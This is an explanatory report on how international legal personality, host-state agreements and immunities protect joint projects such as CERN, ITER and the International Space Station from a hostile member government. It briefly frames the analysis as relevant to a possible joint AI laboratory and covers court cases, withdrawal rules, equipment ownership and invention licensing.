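# International legal personality and host-state agreements as protection for joint projects

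## What is an international organisation, and how could it protect a project from one member's politics?

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty, with its own organs and a legal existence separate from theirs. The United Nations is the best-known example. Others carry out scientific work, including CERN, the particle physics centre on the French-Swiss border; EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France whose members are Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. These bodies own property, sign contracts and employ staff in their own names, and the courts and police of any one member have limited power over them.

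Governments can also run a joint project without such a body, by agreeing to coordinate their national programmes. The choice matters because a large accelerator or reactor takes decades to build and use, while a member's government may change every few years. Setting up an organisation is partly an attempt at entrenchment, which means making a commitment hard for a later government to undo. Governments planning a joint AI laboratory would face the same choice. The laboratory's main assets would be compute (the chips, data centres and power for training and running AI models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

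### Legal personality and the 1949 opinion

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. A company has it under national law, so the company, not its shareholders, owns its factory. In the 1940s it was still disputed whether a body made up of states could have legal personality in international law. The standard authority is *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave after the murder of a UN mediator.

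According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, assassins killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, and other members of the UN mission in Jerusalem in September 1948. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN can bring an international claim against a state responsible for injuring a UN agent on duty, both for its own losses and for those of the victim or the victim's heirs. It also asked how any UN claim on the victim's behalf would fit with the right of the victim's own country, in Bernadotte's case Sweden, to bring one.

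The UN Charter did not settle whether the organisation had international personality, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from what the member states had set up. They had given the UN its own organs and tasks, promised to assist it, and granted it legal capacity and immunities on their territory. A 1946 convention on those immunities created rights and duties between each signatory and the UN, and the court found it difficult to see how such a convention could operate unless both sides were persons in international law. It concluded that the UN was an international person, which meant that it could hold international rights and duties and bring claims to defend its rights. This did not make the UN a state, still less a "super-State". Its rights were narrower than a state's because they depended on the purposes and functions that its members had given it, expressly or by implication.

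The judges let the UN claim in its own name partly because it could hardly do its work if every claim needed joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. They also reasoned that states promise to protect UN agents for the sake of the organisation, so a state that breaks the promise wrongs the organisation, and the UN is "asserting its own right" when it claims. Finally, an agent who had to look to his own government for protection might find his independence compromised, and the Court thought he should be able to count on the UN whether his country was strong or weak. For the same reason, the UN could claim even against the agent's own state.

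The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and voted eleven to four that it could also claim for harm to the victim. On competing claims, they decided by ten to five that the UN must always base its case on a duty owed to itself.

This reasoning matters for a joint project when a member turns hostile. The organisation can protest, negotiate and bring claims without first winning the support of the other members, some of whom may have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel. The hostile member cannot reply that its domestic law governs the matter, because the obligation is international.

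However, the opinion also says that the UN cannot take a claim against a member to a tribunal without that member's consent, just as a state cannot take a claim against another state without its consent. In the Bernadotte case, Israel paid without a court order. The United Nations' *Letter Dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950) records that it paid $54,628 for the UN's monetary losses "without admitting the validity of all the legal contentions". Israel also expressed regret and conceded a list of failures in the police inquiry, which had caught nobody. The UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, accepted this as substantial compliance. Israel wanted to close an incident that had strained its relations with the UN, and a government that did not care about those relations could have refused.

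The other limit is that a small organisation's legal personality, though secure against the members who agreed to it, is less certain against other states. The Court held that the UN had "objective international personality", valid even against non-members, because some fifty states, the vast majority of the international community, had created it. A laboratory with seven or twenty members cannot safely rely on the same argument.

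### International personality and domestic capacity

Drafters of later treaties could state an organisation's legal personality explicitly instead of leaving it to be inferred. Article 5 of ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), covers two aspects of legal personality, each in a short paragraph.

Under the first paragraph, the ITER Organization has international legal personality, including the capacity to make agreements with states and other international organisations. The Court recognised the same status in the UN. This status governs relations between an organisation and governments, and ITER needs it, for example, to conclude a treaty with France about its site.

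The second paragraph gives the organisation legal personality within the territory of each member, with whatever capacity it requires there. It names the powers to make contracts, to acquire and dispose of property, to obtain licences, and to go to court. This status applies to the organisation's dealings with everyone else, such as suppliers, banks, landowners and employees. Without it, the organisation might be unable to buy a crane in a country even though it could exchange diplomatic notes with that country's government.

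Domestic capacity normally depends on implementing law, which is an act within the member's own legal system. The European side of ITER took that step very early. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) gave the future organisation, "in its provisional capacity", the power to hire, own property, obtain licences and sue throughout the European Community. The parties signed the treaty four days later, and it came into force only in October 2007, so ITER could do business in Europe for most of a year before its treaty formally established it.

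If a new government repealed its implementing law while the treaty remained in force, the organisation would keep its international personality but lose some or all of its ability to act inside that country. It would have a good international claim against the member, but it would have practical difficulties with its bank until the member relented. An organisation with only domestic status would be worse off, because an ordinary statute could alter its legal existence, as it can a company's, and it would have no claim of its own against the state.

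### The three instruments

States usually set out an organisation's status in three kinds of document. The founding treaty creates the organisation and its organs and defines its purpose. A host-state agreement, between the organisation and the country where it is based, covers its status, site and immunities there. An agreement or protocol on privileges and immunities applies in the other member states, exempting the organisation from certain taxes, court proceedings and enforcement measures so that it can work independently.

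CERN has all three. Its members adopted its convention in 1953. It made a headquarters agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and a status agreement with France in 1965, when the site spread over the border. CERN and France revised their agreement in 1972. CERN also has a protocol on privileges and immunities. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a presentation from the laboratory's Legal Service, describes this international status as a guarantee of CERN's independent functioning. ITER follows the same pattern, with a separate agreement on privileges and immunities and a headquarters agreement with France.

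Much of the protection a founding treaty offers comes from its amendment rules. Amending the ITER treaty requires a unanimous recommendation from the Council, where all members sit, and then ratification or approval by every party, so no incoming government can rewrite the terms alone. The same rule lets a hostile government block improvements that all the others want.

### What a new government can do to a joint project

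A government that dislikes a project it inherited can leave, stop paying, seize or block the project's assets, sue or regulate it, or call its own people home. An international organisation's legal form mostly protects what the organisation already holds, and does far less to secure what members have yet to deliver.

An international organisation helps most by protecting property. A member has no right to take back equipment that belongs to the organisation, and immunity limits what the member's courts and officials can do to it. A component still in a factory in the member's own country is less protected. Many members of scientific organisations contribute partly in kind, meaning with equipment or services instead of money, and under Article 20 of the ITER treaty no member has to transfer equipment or technology contrary to its own export-control laws. A government could tighten those laws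 and withhold a part without, on the face of the text, breaking the treaty.

Immunity also removes most of the threat of lawsuits, but the host state has some power over the project that the other members lack. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health and the environment, despite its immunities. When the Council votes on these subjects, the decision needs the agreement of Euratom, which the treaty designates as the host party.

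An international organisation cannot force a member to stay, but its treaty can make leaving slow and expensive. Under the terms that the European Commission published with its decision, the ITER treaty runs for an initial 35 years, and no party could give notice to withdraw during the first ten, which ended in October 2017. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which notice is given. Euratom, as host, has no right to withdraw. Any other party that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the decommissioning cost. The remaining members keep the organisation and its property.

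An international organisation gives a project the least protection against a member that stays but withholds money. Non-payment breaches the treaty, and the organisation can say so in its own name. However, Article 25 offers only consultation, mediation by the chair of the Council or a substitute from an uninvolved member, and then a further procedure such as arbitration, which a member unwilling to pay can refuse because the parties must agree to it.

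An international organisation can only partly protect the people who work on a project from one member's politics. ITER employs some of its staff directly, and its members second the others. Neither group may take instructions from any government, and the members have promised not to try to influence them. A government can still decline to send new secondees, and it has more influence over researchers who work at the site but are not employed by the organisation. That group can be large. Favre counted about 3,200 employed personnel at CERN and some 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians, many of them attached to institutions in their home countries.

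### A project without an organisation: the space station

The International Space Station is a joint project without an international organisation of its own. Its governing treaty of January 1998, which Canada attached as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), set up a "cooperative framework" among the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments. The United States leads, and national space agencies and the European Space Agency do the work. The treaty created no new legal person, so there is no station organisation that could own a module, employ an astronaut or bring a claim.

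Each partner instead owns the elements it supplies, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction and control over them and over its nationals on board. Criminal jurisdiction starts from the nationality of the accused. Each partner's financial obligations are subject to its budget process, but it promises to make its best efforts to obtain the funds. Any state may withdraw on one year's notice, after which the partners must try to agree on terms. Only Canada accepted a specific duty in advance. If it leaves, it must ensure that the United States can go on using the Canadian elements, and the two must negotiate a withdrawal agreement that includes compensation for any transfer. The United States and Russia have no matching duty for their elements, which the treaty describes as the station's foundation, so Russia could leave on a year's notice and still own modules that the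 others need.

Russia has not done so, even after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the breakdown in relations that followed. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), the head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Bakanov, announced in July 2026 that the two countries would keep operating the station together until the end of the decade. In October he said the crew exchange, in which cosmonauts fly on American capsules and astronauts on Russian ones, would also continue to 2030, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* (2026). A Russian deputy prime minister spoke of talks on running the station until 2032.

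So a project can survive a severe political rupture with very little legal protection. The most likely reason is that each side needs the other's hardware, but that need protects the project only while both still want a station. An international organisation is meant for the harder case, in which one member no longer wants the project.

The European share of the station already works more like that. The European governments count as a single partner and have entrusted ownership of their elements to the European Space Agency, which is an international organisation. If one of them withdraws, the rights and obligations of the European partner do not change. A new Italian government could therefore leave the agreement without removing any European module. If the United States or Russia withdrew, the remaining partners would have to bargain over the core of the station.

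## Can a member's courts, police or tax office reach the organisation?

A member state's courts, police and tax office mostly cannot reach CERN. The two host states, Switzerland and France, and many other members have agreed not to hear claims against the laboratory in their courts, send police into its buildings without permission, or tax its income. These agreements have exceptions, and for CERN's first half-century only the host states had made them.

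### CERN's immunities, clause by clause

CERN's immunities come from its agreements with Switzerland and France, and from a 2004 Protocol in the other members that have ratified it. The UK Government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007) reproduces the 2004 text, which is more detailed than the Swiss agreement.

Under the Protocol, CERN has immunity from legal process in the exercise of its official activities, so a court must decline to hear a claim against it. There are four exceptions. CERN's Council, where each member state has one vote, can waive the immunity in a particular case. The victim of an accident with a CERN vehicle can sue for damages, and CERN has no immunity over traffic offences. A court may enforce certain arbitration awards against CERN. If CERN sues somebody, the defendant can bring a directly related counter-claim. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord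 entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) grants wider immunity, under which a court can hear a claim only if CERN's Council or its delegate waives the immunity.

Immunity from enforcement is separate, and it matters more to a project that faces a hostile government, because a government that wants a machine can pass a law or issue an order without going to a civil court. The Protocol protects CERN's property, wherever it is, from confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". A member would therefore break the treaty if its parliament nationalised CERN equipment or its police seized it. The exceptions are a waiver by the Council, the temporary needs of an inquiry into a vehicle accident, and the attachment of an employee's salary for a personal debt after a final judgment. Unlike the exceptions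 to immunity from jurisdiction, these do not include arbitration awards. On the wording, a contractor with an unpaid award could take CERN to court but might not be able to seize anything.

CERN's premises are inviolable under both the Swiss agreement and the Protocol, so no official may enter without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative. The Protocol allows officials to presume consent in a fire or similar disaster when there is no time to ask, and it forbids CERN to shelter anyone the police want for a crime. In France the rule covers buildings, fenced land and underground installations, as Senator Taittinger (1972) explained in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* when parliament considered the revised agreement.

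Even so, the site remains French and Swiss territory. France and Switzerland agreed in 1965 that each would apply its own law on its own side of the border. According to a French Sénat report, each country's authorities keep their jurisdiction there, with special arrangements for police interventions.

Under the Protocol, inviolability also covers CERN's archives and every document, "in whatever form", that CERN holds or owns, wherever it is and whoever has it. The police of a member state could not lawfully seize CERN's files from a partner institute in that state.

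CERN's agreement with France also allows it to issue internal regulations that apply across its site and create the conditions it needs to operate. French law continues to apply there.

CERN owes no direct taxes within the scope of its official activities and no customs duties on what it imports or exports for them. Under the Protocol, it can also recover taxes such as VAT on substantial purchases. It does pay charges for services it uses.

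France and CERN argued for years about the scope of the French exemption. According to the senator Pintat's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2015), the French tax authorities wrote in 1983 that CERN's pension fund would not owe registration duties, a tax on property purchases, on its investments in French buildings. They withdrew the concession in 1991, after the fund had acquired its own legal personality, but an international tribunal ruled in 1997 that the fund was legally part of CERN. CERN thought France could not cancel the 1983 letter on its own, and in 2008 it bought two buildings in Paris without paying the €1.2 million due.

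France and CERN settled by treaty in 2013. CERN paid the duties, and France promised to make up the cost with a contribution. In future, the exemption covers only buildings that CERN uses as official premises. Pintat says France wanted to avoid harm to its image as a host of international organisations.

The widest exception is for security, and a government looking for a lawful excuse to interfere would probably use it first. All three treaties leave the state free to take measures for its own security, and neither the Swiss text nor the Protocol defines "security". Under the Protocol, a government that takes such measures must approach CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on ways of protecting the laboratory's interests.

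But CERN could contest the excuse. Under the Protocol, either side may take a dispute to a three-member arbitration tribunal whose award is final. If a government refuses to appoint its arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice can do so at the other side's request. A member that ratifies the Protocol therefore consents in advance to the kind of case the UN could bring against Israel only with Israel's agreement. The tribunal still cannot force a government to obey.

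### How the protection spread from the host states

CERN's founding convention (reproduced in Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*) gave the organisation legal personality in the home territory of every member, but left these immunities to agreements "to be concluded" later. All the members could have granted them from the start, but for fifty years CERN made such agreements only with the countries where it had a site.

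Even in France, the 1965 agreement gave CERN its status only on the land that France leased to it, some 40 hectares. Then the members decided to build a second laboratory on 480 hectares, mostly in France, with a new accelerator in a tunnel about 40 metres down. According to Taittinger, CERN asked for its status to apply throughout French territory, and the French government agreed. The 1972 revision also brought the French terms closer to the Swiss ones.

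CERN had very little legal protection in member states other than its hosts. Its legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, described the effects in the CERN Bulletin interview *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. Only the host states had officially recognised CERN's capacity to make contracts and own property, so its pension fund had trouble investing in some markets. Border officials also delayed staff travelling to work with suppliers.

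This was tolerable while CERN did most of its work on its own site. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN began to build in the 1990s, needed 1,232 large magnets. More than twenty firms in some ten countries made the parts. These crossed borders repeatedly on their way to Geneva, which created tax costs that the French and Swiss customs arrangements could not remove.

The Council set up a working group in 2001 and approved its draft in December 2003. Nine members signed in March 2004. CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004) noted that CERN was catching up with the European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory, which already had international status in all their member states. The Protocol needed twelve ratifications, and Britain provided the twelfth in January 2007. France and Switzerland did not join, because their own agreements remained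 in force.

States are still adopting the Protocol. Slovenia ratified it together with the CERN convention in a law published in its official gazette, Uradni list, as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2025). A Cypriot law of 2026, available on the legal database CyLaw, also contains the Protocol's text.

Each of these countries then has to make its own courts apply the immunities. Scotland did this through an order whose schedule on the *European Organization for Nuclear Research* repeats the exceptions for waiver, vehicles, arbitration and counter-claims. Its wording differs from the treaty's in places. For example, the order gives CERN's property immunity from "suit and legal process", while the Protocol lists many kinds of seizure by every branch of government.

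An amendment to the Protocol takes effect only when every party has accepted it, but any party may withdraw on one year's notice, and the text does not require it to leave CERN as well. A hostile government could therefore end CERN's immunities on its territory within about a year while keeping its membership and vote. This would mainly harm contracts, shipments and investments there, since the accelerators are in the host states. Switzerland can also end its own agreement, but only if talks on revising it fail, and with two years' notice.

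### A contractor in the Swiss courts: Fougerolle v CERN

A dispute over the tunnel for the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), the machine that preceded the LHC, seriously tested CERN's immunity in Switzerland. According to the judgment, in Omnilex's *CERN's jurisdictional immunity despite arbitration clause*, the tunnel is a ring about 27 kilometres around and 60 to 150 metres deep, with three-quarters of it in France. CERN gave the work to Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five companies, under a February 1983 contract that required any dispute to go to arbitrators in Geneva.

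In 1986 the consortium claimed another 430 million Swiss francs for the work. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded it 45 million for the cost of speeding up construction. The companies then asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, to annul the award, according to the report of *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992). CERN pleaded immunity, and in December 1992 the judges ruled the appeal inadmissible.

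Courts in many countries will hear a claim against a foreign state over a commercial contract but refuse claims about acts of government. The judges held that this distinction does not apply to international organisations, so CERN was immune even in a dispute over the price of a tunnel. In exchange for immunity, CERN had undertaken to provide another way of settling disputes. The consortium had already been through arbitration, and by choosing it both sides had excluded review by the Swiss courts.

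The judges also said that an organisation's immunity needs a basis in an international instrument and does not follow from its international personality. In CERN's case, that basis was Article 6 of the 1955 agreement. On that reasoning, an organisation whose host-state agreement lapsed would still exist and own its property, but it could no longer count on the host's courts to decline to hear claims against it.

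### Neighbours in the French courts: Girod de l'Ain

The people living above the tunnel in the Pays de Gex, the French district beside Geneva, had no contract with CERN and therefore no arbitration clause. They could not sue CERN, so they sued the French state. *Contestations autour de la construction de collisionneurs de particules du CERN* (Drouet, Gassmann and Belina, 2021), a student research paper, traces the campaign through the papers of a local trade unionist, Lucile Hanouz.

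In June 1981 the administrative tribunal in Lyon ruled for the campaigners and stopped the digging of an exploratory gallery. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision in December, and the work resumed.

In May 1983 the government declared the LEP project to be of urgent public utility, which let it expropriate land. A nature protection association, the local branch of the CFDT trade union and two landowners each appealed to the Conseil d'État. The case is named after Bertrand Girod de l'Ain, a professor and *Le Monde* journalist who led the association's work on the collider.

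The association argued that France had agreed to CERN's immunity on a 250-hectare site and was now extending it to 6,500 hectares, where 27,000 people lived. It also called the environmental studies inadequate. The published case report, *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990), lists the questions before the court in July 1986, including whether CERN's expansion affected the scope of its immunity, whether France had to amend its agreement with CERN first, and whether the impact studies were good enough. The appeals failed, as Drouet and colleagues record, so the decree stood.

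The danger was smaller than claimed in the argument about 27,000 people. A farmer above the tunnel remained under French law and could still sue anyone except CERN. But not being able to sue CERN was a real loss for residents who believed, for instance, that the tunnelling had partly dried up the river Allondon.

The courts also heard the landowners, who received little money. The state offered about 300 of them ten centimes per square metre for the ground beneath their land. Evelyne Hanouz, Lucile's sister, persuaded the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, to quash an expropriation order in April 1985. A new order for two other plots followed two months later. She received 9 francs 20, and the court refused her last appeal in 1986.

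The question has come up again because CERN wants to build a much larger ring, the Future Circular Collider. *Retour d'expérience sur le LEP et le LHC* (debatpublic.fr, June 2026) sets out the history of the two earlier machines for a French public debate on the project and a parallel Swiss consultation. Residents can therefore make their case before any decree is issued, while the host state can still refuse.

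### ITER's agreement, and the member that stayed out

ITER's founding treaty obliges every member to grant the privileges and immunities that the organisation needs for its work. The members wanted a common text on the details from the beginning, and six of the seven negotiated one, the *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, and signed it on 21 November 2006. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) explains that the United States instead chose to grant the immunities through a domestic statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act.

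The most likely reason is convenience. A government that already has a general statute on international organisations can apply it to another one without asking its legislature to approve a new treaty, and its judges can keep using a text they know. The government also keeps more freedom to change the rules later by a national decision.

In Washington, ITER can rely on the general duty in the founding treaty, but as a result of that freedom it has no detailed list of immunities that the United States promised the other members to keep. The parties were under some pressure at the start, because each had to notify the others, through the treaty's depositary, once it had given effect to the immunities, and the deadline for the Council's first meeting depended on having all the notifications.

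For the six that signed, the immunities resemble CERN's. ITER's premises and archives are inviolable, and it is immune from suit and seizure apart from waiver, vehicle accidents, arbitration awards and salary attachments. The differences run both ways:

| | CERN's Protocol | ITER's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration in written contracts | Compulsory, except in staff contracts | Optional |
| Seizing property to enforce an award | Not among the exceptions | Allowed |
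| Leaving the immunities agreement | One year's notice | No separate exit; it lasts as long as the founding treaty |
| Disputes with a member | Either side can start binding arbitration | Consultation, mediation or another procedure that both sides accept |

A signatory would find ITER's immunities harder to abandon than CERN's, but ITER would have more difficulty than CERN in bringing a defaulting signatory before a tribunal.

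The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008) put into effect ITER's headquarters agreement with France. The agreement repeats ITER's immunities on French soil, subject to French safety law. It also exempts ITER from registration duties when it buys buildings for its own use. France and CERN were then in dispute over the same tax.

### What remedy do outsiders have?

The association in the Pays de Gex complained in 1983 that immunity left CERN in sole charge. How strong that complaint is depends on who was harmed, because the treaties treat a company with a contract far better than a neighbour without one.

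Contractors have a dependable remedy in arbitration. The Protocol requires CERN to include an arbitration clause in its written contracts, except staff contracts, and the procedure must respect due process and lead to a binding result. The 1955 agreement already required satisfactory arrangements for contract disputes, and droit-bilingue.ch's *Host State Act* (2007) shows that Swiss law now requires the government to secure the same undertaking whenever it signs a headquarters agreement. Fougerolle's arbitration took five years and there was no appeal, but the companies won 45 million francs.

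CERN staff can take disputes to an international administrative tribunal. Contractors' employees can sue their employer, which has no immunity. Contractors often work on both sides of the border. According to a report of the French Assemblée nationale, France, Switzerland and CERN have therefore agreed that each contract follows the labour law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place.

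Someone without a contract who suffers damage is in a weaker position, unless a vehicle caused the damage. The Protocol requires CERN to provide an "appropriate" way of settling such claims, but CERN chooses the forum, which may be arbitration or a national court. If CERN offered nothing, the injured person could not use the treaty's own tribunal, which is open only to the states and CERN.

The Protocol also does not bind France or Switzerland, where CERN's neighbours live. The Swiss agreement places a looser duty on CERN to arrange the satisfactory settlement of private-law disputes. The Swiss government could take CERN to arbitration for neglecting that duty, but a resident would first have to persuade the government to act.

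Outsiders also have difficulty gathering evidence, because they cannot inspect the premises without consent. In February 1997 a French radiation-monitoring group, CRII-RAD, published measurements it had taken inside the CERN site without permission. Drouet and colleagues report that it found up to 140 microsieverts an hour in ordinary bins, against a limit of 0.1 for uncontrolled disposal. CERN replied that it checked its waste regularly, and a Swiss monitoring body agreed that there was no danger to health. The residents could not order an inspection of their own.

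Even contractors have less certainty at ITER, because the organisation "may" agree to arbitration but does not have to. The treaty relies more on waiver. The Council must waive an immunity when keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the interests of ITER or its members, but the Council itself judges whether those conditions hold. If ITER owes more compensation than it can pay, its members must consult on how it can meet the debt, but membership does not make them liable.

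Governments drafting a new organisation's founding treaty could close most of this gap by including a standing tribunal where individual neighbours could bring claims, with insurance to cover its awards. The organisation would keep its immunity from seizure, so it would still be as well protected against a hostile member.

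## Who owns the equipment, the money and the inventions?

A government that leaves a joint project can take home only what it owns. On the space station, each partner owns its modules. CERN and ITER own most of their equipment, and a member that pays for a magnet gets no share in it. Members of Intelsat, a satellite organisation, by contrast held investment shares. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) classes members' contributions as revenue from "non-exchange" transactions, an accounting term for receiving something without giving anything of similar value in return.

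Ownership also affects how far the immunities reach. They cover the organisation's property, but not a part that still belongs to a member's supplier.

### What CERN owns

CERN builds and runs its own accelerators and counts them among its assets. Its *Financial Statements 2016* lists property, plant and equipment worth about 8 billion Swiss francs at the end of 2015. That total also includes land and particle detectors that CERN does not legally own. The accountants counted them because CERN controls them.

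CERN leases its land from two of its member states, under agreements made with France in 1965 and 1972 and with Switzerland in 1998. CERN's Legal Service lists the lease with each country separately from the agreements on legal status. The French lease was the first of three agreements that the parties signed on 13 September 1965, according to a text on Google Arts & Culture. Gröniger-Voss (2007) said in a talk that the site covered 112 hectares in Switzerland and 490 in France.

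The LHC's four main detectors, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, record particle collisions. A collaboration of many institutes runs each detector and shares its costs under a memorandum of understanding. CERN is a member of each collaboration on the same footing as the other institutes. A government that left CERN would therefore have a better argument for reclaiming detector parts that its universities had paid for than parts of an accelerator, although the memoranda might rule that out too. It would also have trouble collecting the parts, because officials may not enter CERN's premises without consent, whoever owns the equipment inside.

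### Leaving CERN, or closing it

CERN's founding convention has allowed members to withdraw since 1961. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, or later if the member prefers. The Council can set a minimum period of participation in a programme, which a member must complete before leaving.

The convention gives a departing member no refund. A country that joins must make a special contribution towards the capital already spent, which CERN uses to reduce the other members' payments. As the convention is worded, a state that left and later rejoined would owe a special contribution again, though the Council could take its earlier payments into account when setting the amount.

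CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five members, and its members can agree to dissolve it at any time. Switzerland, as the country where CERN has its seat, would then carry out the liquidation. Unless the members agreed otherwise, any surplus would go to the states that were members at the time of dissolution, in proportion to everything they had paid since joining. A state that had already left would receive nothing, however long it had contributed. The remaining members would have to cover any deficit, in proportion to their current contributions.

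If CERN closed, a deficit seems more likely than a surplus. CERN's accountants assume that there is no market for its scientific equipment, and they give the accelerators no residual value because radioactivity has affected them. CERN could not sell the land. It would also have to pay pensions and dispose of radioactive waste, and its accounts put the cost of disposal at 112 million francs at the end of 2015. The clause that denies a share of the surplus to states that leave therefore costs them little, and a government that expected CERN to close would have a financial reason to leave early.

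ITER's treaty requires it to build up a decommissioning fund while the reactor operates. Within five years of the last experiments, ITER must put the plant into an agreed condition and hand both the plant and the fund to France, which then dismantles the reactor. France's atomic energy commission provides the land free of charge under a deed that was originally due to end in October 2042. The treaty has no formula for sharing out whatever else is left. The Council must settle the arrangements for dissolving ITER at least six years before the treaty expires.

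### How a component becomes ITER's property

ITER receives much of its equipment directly from its members. For example, *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) is the contract for an American instrument, the toroidal interferometer/polarimeter, which measures the density of the hot gas in the reactor by passing laser beams through it.

The United States owes ITER the instrument as part of its contribution, so ITER does not buy it. Under the ITER treaty, each member delivers its contributions through a domestic agency, a legal body in its own country. The American agency, US ITER, agreed to design, make and supply the instrument to ITER's specifications. The contract also covers a second instrument and a port plug, the structure that holds instruments in an opening of the reactor vessel.

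The contract puts the value of the interferometer at 1,723 ITER units of account. One unit was worth $1,000 in January 1989, and ITER adjusts its value in euros for inflation every year. At the 2024 rate the instrument is worth about €3.6 million.

US ITER earns credit towards the American contribution by reaching milestones. At each one, it sends ITER the evidence and requests a credit note. If ITER does not reply within 45 days, the request counts as approved. The credit is based on the agreed value of the work, not its actual cost, so US ITER pays for any overrun. US ITER can also earn credit for equipment before ITER owns it.

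US ITER has to obtain any export licence and deliver the instrument to the site in southern France. It may use the logistics company that ITER Organization and all seven domestic agencies agreed to appoint. Europe, as host, pays for the last part of the journey, from the port of Marseille or the nearby airport. ITER Organization handles the import formalities.

US ITER bears the risk until delivery, so if an instrument is lost at sea, the agency must still supply a replacement. ITER takes on ownership and risk once the instrument has reached the site and passed a preliminary acceptance check. An instrument that had arrived but not yet passed the check would probably still belong to the American side, although inviolability would protect it there. The agencies keep records of the handover. For example, US ITER's *Final Delivery Report for SSEN HV Current Transformers and HV Potential Transformers*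 lists electrical equipment that ITER had received and accepted by 2015.

The change of ownership does not end the American obligations. US ITER must repair or replace defective items free of charge for two years or until the reactor first produces plasma, whichever comes first. It must also supply control software, tools for testing the equipment and spare parts for critical components. These matter if the supplier's government later turns hostile, because a laboratory that cannot repair its own instruments still depends on the supplier.

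Some tests take place after delivery, at the workshop that fits the instruments into the port plug. Equipment that ITER already owns may therefore have to leave the site. If the workshop is in another country, the equipment's legal protection depends on ITER's immunities there.

### Unfinished work in the members' countries

In 2024 ITER received €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind. Cash belongs to ITER as soon as a member pays it, but a component belongs to the member's agency or its supplier for years while the work goes on, and during that time it is subject to the member's budget, courts and export rules.

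The domestic agencies have their own staff and budgets and deal directly with industry, according to ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, was the buyer when it invited bids for six sets of port structures in its *Port Structures Manufacture, Diagnostic Integration, Assembly and Testing* (2025), and the winner will deliver to ITER. The agency's *Model Direct Supply Contract* applies the European Union's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The US Department of Energy attached the whole *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* to one of its contracts.

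Under this system the supplier normally owes its duties to the agency, and ITER is not a party to the contract. If a parliament cut the agency's budget, the agency might stop paying the factory. ITER could complain to the member government, but it could not order the factory to finish the part. A court in that country could also let the supplier's creditors seize the part, and ITER's immunities would not prevent this because the part would not be ITER's property.

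Another factory could not always take over the work. The buyer of sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel gave extra work to its existing contractor. It explained in a notice on TED, the European Union's procurement journal, that changing contractors was technically impossible because the sections were already in production.

The members' parts also depend on one another. The American port plug is designed to hold a European camera system as well as the American instruments, so if the plug never arrived, the Europeans would have nowhere to install their finished camera.

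Governments accept these risks because in-kind supply keeps the spending at home and gives their companies experience with fusion technology. It may also protect the project politically, since firms with ITER contracts have a reason to lobby against their government leaving. That protection weakens as the firms complete their orders, and it does little to stop a government from withholding technology for security reasons, because the firms cannot export without a licence.

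### Who owns the inventions?

At ITER, the owner of an invention usually depends on where the inventor works. The intellectual property annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* gives ITER ownership of whatever its staff invent, including those seconded by members. ITER also owns the inventions of visiting researchers who take part in its general programmes, unless the Council decides otherwise. If a member's agency or supplier invents something while working on the project, the invention belongs to that member's side, and national law determines whether the government or the company owns it. When ITER and a member create something together and cannot separate their contributions, they own it jointly.

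Licences make ownership of inventions less important. For publicly funded fusion research, ITER and every member get a free and irrevocable licence to what the others invent under the treaty. For commercial fusion, the owner can charge for a licence, but it must offer the other members terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. The owner can revoke a commercial licence only if the licensee breaks the contract.

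Companies also keep the older patents and trade secrets they bring to the project. If a component contains patented technology that ITER needs to build, run or repair the reactor, the member that supplied it must give ITER and the other members a free licence for research. ITER also gets a free licence to use the trade secrets, but it must keep them confidential and pay for any damage from misuse. The other members have no right to a free licence for the trade secrets, and the supplying member must only make its best efforts to sell them a licence or the same part.

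All these licences survive a member's withdrawal, so a departing government could not stop ITER from using patented technology in a component it had already delivered. The former member would also keep its licences to inventions from its time as a member. It would have a weak claim to later inventions, because the annex grants licences only to members, but the Council may have to settle details the annex does not cover. Any dispute could go to arbitration only if both sides agreed.

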